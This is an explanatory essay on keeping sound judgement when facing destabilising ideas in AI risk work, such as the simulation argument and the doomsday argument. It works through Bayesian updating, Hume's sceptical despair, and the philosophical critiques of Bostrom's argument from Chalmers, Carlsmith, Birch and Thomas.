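# Keeping Sound Judgement About Simulation Arguments and Other Destabilising Ideas in AI Risk Work

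## What epistemic stability means and which ideas threaten it

Epistemic stability is the ability to revise beliefs in proportion to evidence, even beliefs about fundamentals, while still reasoning and living competently. It has become a practical concern among people who work on AI risk, the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will cause civilisation-scale harm. They encounter an unusual number of unsettling ideas. One is the argument that they may well be living in a computer simulation. Another is an argument that uses their place in the order of human births to estimate how soon humanity is likely to end. There are also forecasts that AI will change the world beyond recognition within years.

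"Epistemic stability" is a working term, and other writers use it or similar terms differently. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, use it to mean agreement between a language model's outputs on related tasks. They found that models often write proofs with a faulty step, then reject the same step when it comes up on its own. People, too, can miss a mistake in the middle of a gripping argument that they would easily spot in isolation. In the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's formal theory, to believe something is to hold it with "resiliently high credence", as Mierzewski (2025) puts it in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*. That kind of resilience applies to one proposition at a time, whereas epistemic stability belongs to a person, who may keep it while giving up any particular proposition.

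The closest older idea to epistemic stability is probably intellectual firmness. Roberts and Wood give it a chapter in *Intellectual Virtues*, a book that aims to guide thinkers rather than define knowledge, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. *Week 8*, a UNC Asheville philosophy course page, places firmness between never changing one's beliefs and always changing them. Epistemic stability likewise lies between dogmatism, in which a person's beliefs never change whatever the new evidence or arguments, and volatility, in which they change to fit the latest argument.

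### Credence, priors and updating

"In proportion to evidence" has a fairly exact meaning. A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, and a prior is her credence before a given piece of evidence came in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the standard rule for updating a prior, which is to drop every possibility the evidence rules out, then scale up the probabilities of the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1.

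Take someone with a prior of 10% that AI will transform the economy within ten years. A new system is about to sit a hard test. She thinks it has a 60% chance of passing if the claim is true and a 20% chance if the claim is false. Picture 100 equally likely ways for the world to be. The claim is true in 10 of them, and the system passes in 6 of those. It is false in the other 90, and the system passes in 18 of those. Now the system passes. She strikes out the 76 cases in which it fails, and the claim is true in 6 of the remaining 24, so her new credence is 25%. As a formula, with H for the claim and E for the pass:

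P(H | E) = (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.25

A fail would have lowered her credence to 4 in 76, about 5%. If she weights her credence after each result by how likely she thought that result was, the average is 10%, where she began. This gives a check for volatility, since someone who can predict that next month's essay will raise her credence should either raise it now or distrust the essay's effect on her.

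The size of her update depends on the ratio of 60 to 20. Evidence three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false moves her credence from 10% to 25%. To get from 10% to 90%, she would need evidence 81 times as likely, and very few essays provide that. A dogmatist either stays at 10% even when the ratio is large or starts from a credence of exactly zero, which no evidence can raise.

The rule leaves the choice of prior open, so two people can both be stable and still disagree for years. With a prior of 1%, the same pass raises a person's credence only to about 3%, and she has updated just as correctly. Some Bayesians accept any coherent prior. Others also want priors to be free of bias, which they usually take to mean spreading credence evenly across possibilities when there is no reason to favour one, though that principle has long been disputed.

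Arguments are harder to handle than test results, because it is often unclear how likely a convincing argument would be if its conclusion were false. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2019) describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky's alternative history of the ancient world and finding it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct too, and kept changing his mind through several more rounds of replies. He escaped this cycle by reading other fringe historians, whose theories contradicted one another even though each seemed practically proven. At least some false theories in this field therefore seemed as convincing to him as a true one would. This made the likelihood ratio for a convincing theory about 1, so he should stay at his prior.

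That is a good argument, and it shows that refusing to update need not be dogmatic. Alexander overstates it when he says he would refuse to admit the slightest possibility that the other side is right, since ignoring an argument leaves the prior unchanged rather than reducing it to zero. He applies the policy only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He also grants that it has a drawback, because the people who discover that something basic is wrong are those who never learn such helplessness.

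### Belief change, distress and disorder

People tend to confuse a large change in credence with distress or a mental disorder, but each can occur without the others.

The encyclopedia's main example illustrates a large change in belief without distress. In 1919 Arthur Eddington's eclipse expeditions observed the Sun's gravity bending starlight, as Einstein had predicted. Anyone who had been confident of the opposite had to shift most of their credence elsewhere. The strongest reaction the encyclopedia describes is physicists' surprise.

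Distress can also arise without new evidence. The philosopher David Hume imagined a man hanging over a precipice in a sturdy iron cage, who is afraid even though he has every reason to think he is safe. According to the reading of this passage in a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Louis Loeb's *Stability and Justification in Hume's Treatise*, the fear makes the danger vivid, which starts to unsettle the man's belief that he is safe. If so, distress can cause a change of credence as well as result from one, and a distressed person may mistake the feeling for a discovery.

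As for disorder alone, someone who has had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder since childhood has a recognised diagnosis, and it need not involve any upheaval in her view of the world or any distress over an idea. (The clinical definitions that matter most for unsettling ideas, those of derealisation and delusion, need separate treatment.)

Keeping these apart prevents some bad inferences. Whether someone loses sleep over the simulation argument is not evidence for or against it. An unusual belief does not mean that its holder is ill. When someone is ill, a better counter-argument is probably not what they need most.

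### The marks of a destabilising idea

Plenty of claims are surprising, and most of them do nobody any harm. The ones that tend to knock people off balance share some features:

- They concern everything at once. Eddington's astronomers could doubt Newton while they trusted their telescopes and their memories. An idea about the whole of reality casts doubt on the telescopes and the memories too.
- Nobody can test them soon. With no evidence on the way, credence moves only when someone produces another argument, and this is where a volatile person fares worst.
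- They seem to bear on every decision, so there is no part of the day in which a person can put them down.
- Few people nearby share them. Friends who think about the same question catch mistakes, and they also make the question feel ordinary.

This is a way of sorting cases rather than a finding, and the ideas that trouble people around AI risk fit it unevenly.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument holds that either civilisations like ours almost never run many simulations of people like us, or we are probably simulated people ("sims") ourselves. The argument concerns everything at once, since a sim's physics, history and neighbours would all be part of the program, and nobody has agreed on an experiment that would settle it. How it should affect decisions is much less clear. Alexander says he has never heard a coherent argument against it, and has never met anyone who fully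 accepts it and lives accordingly. Perhaps people are inconsistent, or perhaps the argument implies very little about how to live. Many people have heard of it, so the loneliness mainly affects those who take it to heart.

Anthropic reasoning means drawing conclusions from the fact that one exists as a particular observer at a particular place and time. The best-known example is the doomsday argument, which holds that if trillions of people were still to be born, it would be an odd coincidence to be born so early, so perhaps there will not be trillions. This argument is less sweeping than the simulation argument because it gives no reason to doubt one's senses, other people or the laws of physics, and it affects plans for the coming centuries more than daily plans. But no result due next year will confirm or refute it, and few people outside philosophy can help someone think it through.

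Forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, are sweeping, but they leave ordinary methods of inquiry intact, and some of their predictions can be checked regularly. When Arkoudas and Batzoglou ran 24 models released since late 2024 through their proof tasks, they found very rapid advances alongside sharp remaining limits, and anyone who had written down a prediction beforehand could have checked it against those results. These forecasts do fit the list in how they affect decisions. What to study, how much to save and whether to have children all look different if the forecasts are right, and some newcomers become unsure whether ordinary moral rules or an afternoon with friends still make sense. Someone working at an AI company may share the belief with half the office but perhaps with no one in their family. These forecasts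 may well disturb more lives than the simulation argument, though they are much easier to check.

### Hume's despair and recovery

Destabilising ideas are much older than computers. In *Conclusion of this book*, the last section of Book I of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume describes how his doubts about human reason drove him to despair and how he recovered. His doubts have every mark on the list, including the loneliness. He calls on others to join him, but nobody will, and he notices that his opinions "loosen and fall of themselves, when unsupported by the approbation of others". The passage is a literary performance as well as a report, and we can't know how closely it follows what he experienced.

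When Hume looks for his grounds for believing anything, he finds, even after the most careful reasoning, only a strong tendency to see the matter in a certain light. He concludes that memory, the senses and the understanding all rest on the imagination, the faculty that makes some ideas more vivid than others. Earlier in the *Treatise* he had argued that reason left to itself would destroy all confidence, because every judgement calls for a check on the judge's reliability, that check calls for another, and each round takes away some confidence until none remains. In practice people escape this because their minds are weak and can barely keep hold of reasoning so remote from daily life.

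Hume considers turning that weakness into a rule against accepting any refined reasoning, but he finds that the rule would abolish science. It would also favour one quirk of the imagination without grounds for refusing the others, and it would itself depend on refined reasoning. He concludes that we have "no choice left but betwixt a false reason and none at all". Soon he is ready to reject all belief, can see no opinion as more probable than another, and asks, "Where am I, or what?" Alexander's policy avoids the worst of the rule's problems because it covers only fields in which he had watched himself fail.

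Then he has dinner, plays backgammon and talks with friends. After three or four hours his speculations look so "cold, and strain'd, and ridiculous" that he cannot bring himself to continue them.

Hume's evening of backgammon with friends is hardly an answer to his sceptical argument, and he does not claim that it is. He writes that reason cannot dispel the clouds of doubt and that nature does it instead. He found no flaw in the argument while he played. It looked ridiculous to him after dinner, but it would have done so whether it was right or wrong. His despair was no better a guide to whether the argument was right. By his own account, he was pushed into it by staring so intensely at the contradictions that it had "heated my brain". If the collapse owed more to the staring than to the arguments, the evening with friends undid a change of belief that had been largely unwarranted.

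Hume gives his reasons later, once he is calm. He proposes that we should assent to reason when, and only when, it is lively and mixes with some natural inclination. This rule is shaky. The review of Loeb's book points out that if liveliness alone justified belief, Hume would have no grounds for objecting to superstition, which can be very lively. Hume does require lively *reasoning*, which helps a little, but the rule doesn't protect a person with a natural inclination towards thoughts of doom.

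Hume's next consideration is better. People can't confine their minds to daily affairs, so they have to choose a guide for thinking beyond them. He prefers philosophy to superstition because errors in religion are dangerous and errors in philosophy "only ridiculous". This argument compares the harm each guide can do, so it doesn't need to refute the sceptic. He adds that a true sceptic will be unsure of his doubts as well as his convictions. This applies directly to his earlier despair, in which he hadn't questioned his doubts.

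So the recovery was a change of mood, and the reasoning that followed was an argument for keeping the new mood. That argument is mostly practical, and explains how someone can go on living and inquiring while a serious objection remains unanswered.

Loeb's reading of the *Treatise* as a whole is bleaker. He argues that Hume equates justified belief with stable belief, then loses hope of finding any stable position for a fully reflective person, so unreflective people end up better justified than philosophers. The Great Thinkers' summary of *Stability and Justification in Hume's "Treatise"* concludes "so much the worse" for prizing reflection. By that standard, the safest course is to avoid disturbing arguments altogether, whereas epistemic stability is the ability to consider one and still think clearly. Hume had some sympathy for the safe course. He wrote that England's many honest gentlemen,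 who never thought about such questions, did well to stay as they were, though he himself went back to his books.

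## How strong the simulation argument is

The premises of the simulation argument differ a good deal in strength, so it helps to assess them one at a time. Philosophers had long asked how people can know that a demon isn't deceiving them, or that they aren't brains in vats. A common answer is that people can't rule out these scenarios but may give them a very low prior. In his 2003 argument, Bostrom instead starts by granting that science has the world roughly right, then tries to show that what we know about computers is a specific reason to think we may live inside one.

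### The argument and its formula

The reasoning has four steps:

1. Consciousness does not depend on living cells. A computer running the right program would have experiences like ours. Bostrom assumes this rather than arguing for it.
2. A technologically mature civilisation, meaning one with vastly greater powers than ours, could run an enormous number of "ancestor simulations". These are detailed simulations of its own past, with conscious people in them, and they would take only a tiny fraction of its computing power.
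3. So sims with experiences like ours vastly outnumber non-sims, unless almost no civilisations reach maturity or almost none of the mature ones care to run such simulations.
4. If sims vastly outnumber non-sims, and nothing in our experience shows which we are, we should be almost certain that we are sims.

The last step relies on the indifference principle, the rule that a person should split their credence evenly among the observers they might be when they have no evidence about which one they are.

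Bostrom (2009) argues in *The Simulation Argument* that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations at our level die out before maturity, almost all mature civilisations lose interest in running ancestor simulations, or we are almost certainly sims. He does not conclude outright that we are sims.

Behind the third step is a formula for the fraction of observers with experiences like ours who are sims:

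fraction = x / (x + 1)

Here x is the number of simulated histories for every original one. It equals the share of civilisations that reach maturity, times the share of those that run ancestor simulations, times the average number that each of those runs. Bostrom treats every history as having the same number of people, so that number cancels out.

If 1% of 10,000 civilisations at our level reach maturity, and 1% of those run ancestor simulations, then one civilisation runs them. If it runs 1,000,000, there are 100 simulated histories for every original one, so 100/101 of all histories, or about 99%, are simulated. If it runs only 1,000, there is one simulated history for every ten originals, and the fraction is 1/11, or about 9%.

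Bostrom expects civilisations that run simulations to run so many that most people with experiences like ours would be simulated, even if few civilisations survive long enough to run them and few of those choose to. If the ones that did averaged a trillion simulations each, the simulated share would stay below 10% only if fewer than one civilisation in nine trillion ever ran any, so even a 99% extinction rate would make no real difference.

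In the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, a supplement to his 2022 book, David Chalmers points out two faults in the formula. It counts everyone who lived before maturity, even people in the distant past, as having experiences like ours, and it treats every simulation as covering the whole of history, when many would probably be more local. He thinks such errors change the figures by perhaps a couple of orders of magnitude, which would reduce the 99% in the example to 50% but would hardly matter if the average were a trillion. He worries more about beings who have experiences like ours but are neither early humans nor sims. A mature civilisation might build robots with such experiences, or raise biological people in replicas of its past.

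*A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (Bostrom and Kulczycki, 2011) also reported a bug. Civilisations might differ hugely in how many people live in them before maturity. If the ones that never run simulations have by far the most people, most people could be non-sims even though most civilisations run simulations. One of the paper's two patches is to assume that the length of this early phase does not vary by a vast factor. Wehr (2017), a draft that tries to put the patched arguments into formal logic, claims that both patches contain errors and that the corrected versions are much less impressive. This dispute is about what sort of averages Bostrom needs, and most philosophical critics grant him those.

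Nobody knows the real fraction, so a person has to turn her guesses about it into a credence. In *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, Birch (2012) gives the example of someone with a credence of 70% that almost no civilisations reach maturity or almost no mature ones are interested in running simulations. She must then give at least 30% to a world in which sims vastly outnumber non-sims. By the indifference principle, she should assign nearly all of that 30% to being a sim herself.

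Chalmers points out that Bostrom's premises show only that we should be very confident that one of the three outcomes is true, which someone with a 30% credence in being a sim can accept. They do not show that we should be almost certain we are sims if the first two outcomes are false, since we may not know that they are false.

### Sim blockers

Chalmers calls anything that would stop simulated beings ("sims") from outnumbering non-sims a "sim blocker". He finds it fairly arbitrary that Bostrom includes two of them in his conclusion and assumes there are no others. In Chalmers's own version, we should be highly confident that we are sims, or that humanlike sims are impossible, or that they are possible but few humanlike non-sims will create them.

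Humanlike sims might be impossible because no program could be intelligent, because no program could be conscious, or because they would need too much computing power. If they are possible, there are still several ways for them to be rare:

- Non-sims die out before they can create them.
- Non-sims choose not to create them, or take care to create only unconscious ones.
- Non-sims create even more non-sims with experiences like ours, such as the robots and replicas above.
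- We are the only humanlike non-sims in the galaxy, and as it happens we never create any sims.

It is easy to underrate how much the argument depends on there being many civilisations. Bostrom's first two outcomes are claims about almost all civilisations, so if there are many, something would have to explain why so many end the same way. If there is only one, one of those outcomes holds if that civilisation fails or loses interest in running simulations.

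Consciousness may be the most important blocker, because no amount of computing power would remove it. In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, Saad (2023) gives about a 60% chance that large simulations with conscious minds will become feasible, provided nothing halts technological progress in the next century. If they do, he gives about a 25% chance that nobody will run them on a large scale, which leaves a 45% chance overall that somebody will. But by "large scale" he means at least thousands of simulations, each modelling at least tens of thousands of minds. That could come to only tens of millions of sims, far fewer than the people alive today, and their lives might be nothing like ours. So if humanity is alone, his figures put the chance of a world dominated by sims like us below 45%.

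*Choosing* not to create sims may also be more likely than it sounds. *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* argues that a civilisation has reason to hold back from running simulations because its own simulators might switch it off. If mature civilisations generally reasoned this way, few would run simulations, and we would probably not be sims.

Bostrom and Chalmers both accept some form of the indifference principle, so their estimates of the probability that we are sims mostly reflect how likely they think the blockers are. Bostrom (2003), in *The Simulation Argument*, an article for the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, wrote of a "significant probability" that the reader is living in a computer simulation. He seems at that time to have divided his credence about evenly among the three outcomes, which gives roughly a third to being a sim. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*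 puts the figure he defended in 2005 at about 20%, and he has declined to give one in later interviews. Chalmers has said the probability is over 25%.

### Squids, a bookshelf and specks of light

Bostrom defends the indifference principle with an analogy. Suppose 60% of people carry a stretch of junk DNA that has no visible effects. Someone who knows this, and has no other evidence about whether she carries it, should be 60% confident that she does. He argues that being a sim is like carrying the DNA, because a sim's experiences would be no different in kind from anyone else's.

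The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tests the principle on a series of imaginary cases. In one, a person wakes up in a white room with the number 3 on her hand. She reads on a sign that someone called Bob has made nine sims and one non-sim, put them all in white rooms with the same sign, and given each a number from a hat. If she believes the sign, her credence that she is a sim should be about 90%. Her number isn't evidence either way, because Bob drew it at random.

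Now suppose the sign adds that the nine sims are squid-people with tentacles and the non-sim is human. She looks down and sees human arms. If she believes the sign, her credence that she is a sim should be about zero.

Carlsmith thinks our position is closer to the case with the squids. Suppose we learned that humanity was alone in the universe and would one day run vast numbers of simulations, but that a strictly enforced law allowed only simulations of squid-people. There would be far more sims than non-sims, but none of the sims would see what we see. The same would be true if the law required all sims to have blurrier vision than ours, or to be far better-looking and happier than any human alive. It would be true even if people did their best to simulate our century accurately, because they would get details wrong. For example, nobody will remember which books stood on Carlsmith's shelf.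 So on his ordinary picture of the world, only one person ever sees that shelf, and he is a non-sim who lived before the simulations began.

This looks like a cheat, and Carlsmith agrees that a bookshelf is a bad reason for thinking oneself a non-sim. To show why, he imagines a scientist who has built a machine that records all her experiences in a certain room. If she presses a red button there, the machine will create nine sims with exactly those experiences, including that of being about to press the button. As she reaches for it, she should suspect that she is one of the nine. Now suppose the machine has a slight fault, so that the random specks of light in a person's vision come out differently in the sims. If she could conclude from one particular speck that she must be the original, then a note from a student who had just repaired the fault should move her from near-certainty that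 she is a non-sim to 90% confidence that she is a sim. It is hard to believe that such a small visual difference could justify so large a change.

The speck, the bookshelf and the human arms are all details that, according to the person's own view of the world, no sim shares. Carlsmith concludes that all three cases should be treated the same way, even though pointing to one's human arms seems much more reasonable than pointing to a speck.

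He therefore rejects what could be called the lost-on-the-map version of the simulation argument. In this version a person draws a map of the world as she believes it to be, finds far more sims than non-sims on it, and realises that she can't tell which of them is her. This works only when the map contains other observers with *exactly* her experiences, because otherwise she can tell where she is from the details of her experience.

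In a thought experiment by Adam Elga, retold by Chalmers, the villain Dr Evil is about to press a button that will destroy the Earth. Its defenders create ten exact duplicates of him and threaten to torture any duplicate who presses the button. If he ought to think himself ten times as likely to be a duplicate as the original, he has good reason not to press it. But many philosophers hold that the real Dr Evil has reason to believe he is the original. *Freak Observers and the Simulation Argument* (2013) also rejects the underlying inference, after showing that a parallel argument would imply that each of us is a mind formed by a random physical fluctuation.

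Other critics say that the real table a person sees is evidence that no sim has. Chalmers asks them to imagine that nine in ten zoo zebras are holograms. A visitor looking at a real zebra should still be 90% confident that it is a hologram, because what she knows about zoos cancels the support that seeing a real zebra would otherwise give for believing it is real. That seems right, and the same reasoning applies to the table.

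Another objection is that we can't be the sims our descendants create, because we come before them. Chalmers is willing to leave those sims out of the count and rely on sims that others have created. The argument then requires other civilisations to exist, which makes it more vulnerable to the possibility that we are alone.

The indifference principle also runs into trouble with infinitely many observers, because dividing probability evenly among them gives each one zero. Carlsmith replies that the argument needs only the weaker claim that someone in the white room with the number on her hand should not be strangely confident that she is the one non-sim. This weaker claim is hard to deny, but applying it to people who do not have the same experiences is a problem.

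### Comparing worlds before looking at them

Carlsmith prefers a version that starts from priors. In it, people have to settle their priors before birth, knowing nothing about their own lives. An angel tells one of them to consider a world with one original 21st century and nine realistic but imperfect simulations of it. She shows him a photograph of a bookshelf that will turn up in just one of the ten. Nothing in the photograph suggests that the bookshelf is likelier to be in the original century than in the first simulation, or in the first simulation than in the second. So he gives the same prior to all ten possible worlds, which differ only in where the bookshelf is.

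Then he is born and sees the bookshelf. It appears in all ten worlds, so seeing it rules out none of them, and by the usual rule for updating they stay equally likely. Whatever probability he gives to the world in which the bookshelf is in the original century, he has to give nine times as much to the nine in which it is in a simulation. If he gives 5% to the first, for example, he has to give 45% to the others. He can therefore never give more than 10% to being a non-sim in a world of this kind, and with a million simulations instead of nine, the limit falls to about one in a million.

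This explains what was wrong with pointing to the bookshelf. It shows a person where he is if the world is as he pictures it, but he had not considered nine other possibilities that were at least as likely.

The priors version also applies to the squid case. In some possible worlds, one species simulates nine planets of another and deceives those sims into expecting to simulate a third species some day. Humans may be the simulators and squids the sims, or some other species may be simulating humans, who wrongly expect to simulate squids. If nothing about humans makes them better suited to one role than the other, a law that allows only squid simulations gives us little reason to think we aren't sims.

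Unequal priors weaken the argument less than one might hope. Suppose humans are ten times as likely to be the simulators as to be the sims on any particular planet, and there are 1,000 simulated planets. The odds are still 1,000 to 10 that humans are sims, a probability of about 99%.

The weak point is the idea of worlds with a similar structure. A longstanding puzzle illustrates the problem with a box factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. How likely is a cube to have sides of less than half a foot? Someone who spreads her credence evenly over lengths will answer 1/2. Someone who spreads it evenly over areas will answer 1/4, because such a cube has faces of less than a quarter of a square foot, and someone who spreads it evenly over volumes will answer 1/8. Treating similar possibilities equally gives no definite answer until someone has decided what counts as similar.

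Bostrom has said that his principle avoids such puzzles because it concerns only which observer one is. As Carlsmith notes, that defence suits the lost-on-the-map version, where there is only one world. The puzzles return when the comparison is between different worlds. They hardly affect the specks of light, since worlds that differ only in where a speck appears are about as alike as two worlds can be. They matter more for the squids. If the law required every squid to have a label in its field of vision reading "you are a sim", the world in which humans are unlabelled sims would no longer match, and the angel's questions would have no obvious answers.

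Carlsmith thinks the priors version is the best form of the argument, but he is wary of it because large enough numbers of possible sims can outweigh almost any evidence, much as in Pascal's mugging. How to compare worlds with different numbers of observers is still a disputed question in anthropic reasoning.

### The charge of selective scepticism

Selective scepticism is doubting some parts of one's picture of the world while relying on other parts, without a reason for the difference. Birch argues that Bostrom needs three claims to make his argument work, or at least can't plausibly deny any of them, and that they contradict one another:

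- **Good Evidence:** science gives us good evidence about the physical limits of computing. Without this there is no reason to expect vast numbers of sims.
- **Impoverished Evidence:** nothing we observe supports any claim that bears on whether we are sims, such as the claim that we have real hands. Without this there is no place for the indifference principle, because we would have evidence to go on.
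- **Parity of Evidence:** we know about our own hands at least as well as we know about the limits of computing.

Bostrom might give up Good Evidence and make the weaker claim that either we are sims already, or our science is reliable and one of his three outcomes holds. Birch changes the DNA analogy to show why this is not enough. Suppose a person hears that 60% of people carry the junk DNA, but knows that only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure. If she has no idea whether she is a carrier, she has no reason to trust the figure. If she has some reason to think she is a non-carrier, she has evidence about her own case and shouldn't rely on indifference. Either way, she need not raise her credence that she is a carrier to 60%.

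Another reply is to deny Parity of Evidence. A sim who finds powerful computers around her might reason that the computer running her world must be at least as powerful. Chalmers argues like this in reply to the objection that we know nothing about the physics of the next universe up. If our world can support simulations, he says, so can any world that contains ours. Birch answers that simulators need only create the *appearance* of powerful computers, which they could do by simulating a single observer's experiences. His answer is especially strong at present because nobody in our world has run an ancestor simulation. We have only extrapolations from chips and physics, and faking the data behind those would take far fewer resources than building the machines.

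Bostrom and Chalmers have each argued that the charge fails whether or not we are in a simulation. Bostrom replies that if we are in one, then simulations are clearly possible and we are sims. If we are not, then our evidence about computing is sound and his three-way conclusion follows. Carlsmith finds a mistake in the second half of this reply. If we suppose that we are not in a simulation, we have already ruled out the outcome in which we are sims, so that half can support only extinction or loss of interest. Any credence in being a sim has to come from the first half, which merely assumes that we are sims.

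Chalmers instead divides the possibilities by whether our evidence about computing power is badly misleading. If it is, he argues, we are probably sims, because being in a simulation is the most likely way for that evidence to mislead us. If it isn't, we are probably sims by the original argument. This avoids Bostrom's mistake, since a sim could have accurate evidence about computing. But Carlsmith objects to both halves. The evidence could also mislead us because scientists have got it wrong. For example, a mind may take far more computing than they think, which would be a sim blocker. If the evidence is accurate, he asks why a person should trust what she has learned about computers while discarding other things she has learned that would make her a non-sim.

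He illustrates the problem with another sign in a white room. The sign tells a human reader that there are nine sims and one non-sim, that the sims are squids, and that the signs the sims see give false information about which animals are which. If she believes all of this, she must conclude that she is the non-sim, but if she believes none of it, she has no reason to think there are nine sims. To reach a 90% credence that she is a sim, she must believe the sign about how many sims there are but not about their being squids.

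She has some reason to do that. According to the sign, signs in this place are false about animals and true about numbers. The priors version turns this into a general defence by treating worlds in which the roles are swapped as equally likely from the start. Birch similarly grants that the scepticism would be reasonable if real and simulated experience were, in general, equally good guides to the limits of computing, but he sees no reason to believe that they are.

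The argument therefore depends heavily on what most simulations would be like. Historians simulating their own past would presumably copy their own physics, so their sims would be right about computing. Simulators with other purposes might invent a different physics, which would make their sims' estimates of computing power worthless. Carlsmith thinks it far from crazy to expect simulators to copy their own physics, since people's fictional worlds usually resemble their own, but he is uneasy about anyone being confident of this. Birch's objection seems right against the claim that ordinary science *by itself* shows we may well be sims. It is weaker against someone who already gave a fair prior probability to worlds full of accurate simulations.

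### Thomas's argument for near-certainty

Bostrom's argument is only as strong as our belief that sims outnumber non-sims, as Riley Harris points out in a *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher Teruji Thomas. Thomas's *Simulation Expectation* (2021) tries to do without that belief. As Carlsmith reconstructs it, Thomas's argument needs only a modest chance that, if we are non-sims, we will create a great many sims.

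Suppose someone is sure that she is a non-sim, and thinks there is a 1% chance that humanity will run a million simulations of lives like hers and a 99% chance that it will run none. If she then accepts the simulation argument, she must think she is a million times as likely to be a sim in a world with a million simulations as a non-sim in one. On Thomas's reasoning, the two possibilities in which she is a non-sim stay at 1 to 99, so the odds across all three are 1,000,000 to 1 to 99. Her credence in being a sim is now about 99.99%, although she began by thinking it 99% likely that humanity would never run any simulations.

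Carlsmith objects that she doesn't have to keep the ratio of 1 to 99. According to the simulation argument, being a non-sim in a world full of sims is far less likely than it seems, and she can accept that by lowering the 1%. If she gives a probability of one in a thousand to being a sim, then being a non-sim with a million simulations in her future gets one in a billion. Nearly all the rest goes to being a non-sim in a world without simulations, so she can satisfy the argument's constraint and still be almost sure that she is a non-sim.

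This also has an odd result, because she becomes practically certain, without consulting any engineering evidence, that if she is a non-sim her descendants will never run many simulations. Carlsmith admits that this is presumptuous, but he finds it less presumptuous than near-certainty that one is a sim, especially in a world where every scientific finding suggests that simulations are impractical. He seems right about that. Thomas has shown that a person can't accept the constraint and also keep her expectations for a non-simulated future unchanged, but the expectations look easier to give up.

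Thomas also denies that finding many simulations running, or running them ourselves, must raise the odds that we are sims. This claim is worth considering whether or not the main argument succeeds. For example, simulators might prevent their sims from running simulations in order to save computing power. Successfully running a simulation would then be evidence that we are not sims.

### Whether an important life is a clue

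People working on AI risk sometimes meet a more personal version of the idea. They seem to live at a turning point in history, close to the people shaping it, and may reason that simulators would be more interested in lives like theirs than in ordinary ones.

Carlsmith compares Donald Trump with a janitor in Des Moines. Suppose future simulators will run many simulations of the whole period, plus a vast number about Trump alone, and both men give 60% to sim blockers. By the indifference principle, the janitor should put almost all of the remaining 40% on being a sim, because the simulations of the whole period already contain far more copies of him than the one original. Trump should do the same, since his extra simulations only shrink the already negligible part of that 40% left for being the original. Both men therefore end up with a probability of about 40% that they are sims.

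If someone is a sim, his unusual life may be evidence about what kind of simulation he is in. It is further evidence that he is a sim only if it makes the blockers less likely, and Carlsmith has found no good argument that it does. He suspects that the idea that an unusual life points to a simulation persuades people much more than it should. The idea is flattering, and a simulation is the explanation that comes to mind most easily when a person's life feels improbable.

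### What credence a careful reader may hold

Suppose someone gives a 69% probability to a world with few or no sims, 30% to being a non-sim in a world full of them, and 1% to being a sim. If the priors version is right, she can't keep the 30%, but she doesn't have to move all of it to being a sim. If she does, her probability of being a sim rises to 31%. If she decides instead that she was wrong to expect a world full of sims, she drops the 30% and scales up the rest, and her probability of being a sim is about 1.4%.

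Most of the disagreement is about that 30%. Anyone who doubts that programs can be conscious, or that mature civilisations would simulate people like us, starts with a much smaller figure and has little to move. Those who reject the indifference principle even for exact duplicates can leave the 30% where it is. Bostrom and Chalmers would move most of it to being a sim, since they have already counted the blockers they find plausible. Birch would not, because he thinks a sim has no good evidence about how many sims there are. On Thomas's reasoning, she would keep the ratio of 30 to 69 fixed and raise her credence in being a sim until it was far larger than both.

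A careful reader may reasonably put the probability that we are in a simulation anywhere from about 1% to about a third. To go much higher, she would have to be confident that none of the blockers holds and that our science is a good guide to the world outside the simulation. To go much lower, she would need a strong prior against worlds full of sims, or a strong view about consciousness or duplicates. Neither position is irrational, but each needs an argument for the premise it depends on.

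An exact figure within that range means little, because the priors version is only a few years old, relies on very large numbers, and has no settled account of which worlds count as similar. If someone's credence rises from 5% to 25% after a weekend of reading, they should be able to name the premise they changed their mind about.

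## Anthropic puzzles and beliefs that undermine their own evidence

The best version of the simulation argument leaves open how a person should compare possible worlds that contain different numbers of observers. The doomsday argument raises the same question with simpler arithmetic, which makes it easier to see how much depends on the answer.

### The doomsday argument in numbers

About 108 billion humans have lived so far, according to an estimate in *Doomsday Argument*. The birth rank of someone alive today, meaning their place in the order of all human births, is therefore roughly 100 billion. Suppose humanity will either die out after 200 billion births or spread through the galaxy and reach a total of 200 trillion. Suppose too that someone who has weighed the ordinary evidence about war, disease and new technology finds these two futures equally likely.

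She now treats herself as a random draw from all humans who will ever live. Her chance of drawing any particular birth rank is one in 200 billion if the total is small and one in 200 trillion if it is large, so her actual rank is 1,000 times as likely if the total is small. Her odds in favour of the small total go from even to 1,000 to 1, which raises her credence in it from 50% to 99.9%.

The physicist Brandon Carter discovered the doomsday argument, and the philosopher John Leslie was the first to set it out clearly in print. Leslie stresses that it only shifts a probability and does not show that doom is near. In *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002), Bostrom starts with a prior of 5% for the small total of 200 billion people and ends at about 98%. He uses a birth rank of 60 billion, but any rank below 200 billion would give the same result, because each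 is 1,000 times as likely on the small total as on the large one. A person would have to start at about 0.1% to end at 50%.

A cruder version, by the physicist Richard Gott, leaves out the prior. Gott reasons that someone who encounters a thing at a random moment in its life has a 95% chance of seeing it in the middle 95% of that life, so its future should last between 1/39 of its past and 39 times its past. For a species about 200,000 years old, that gives between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. Bostrom replies that a terrorist who has a truck full of explosives and plans to blow up Stonehenge tonight would be foolish to forecast its future this way. People also know things about humanity's prospects, and the prior is how a forecast takes that knowledge into account.

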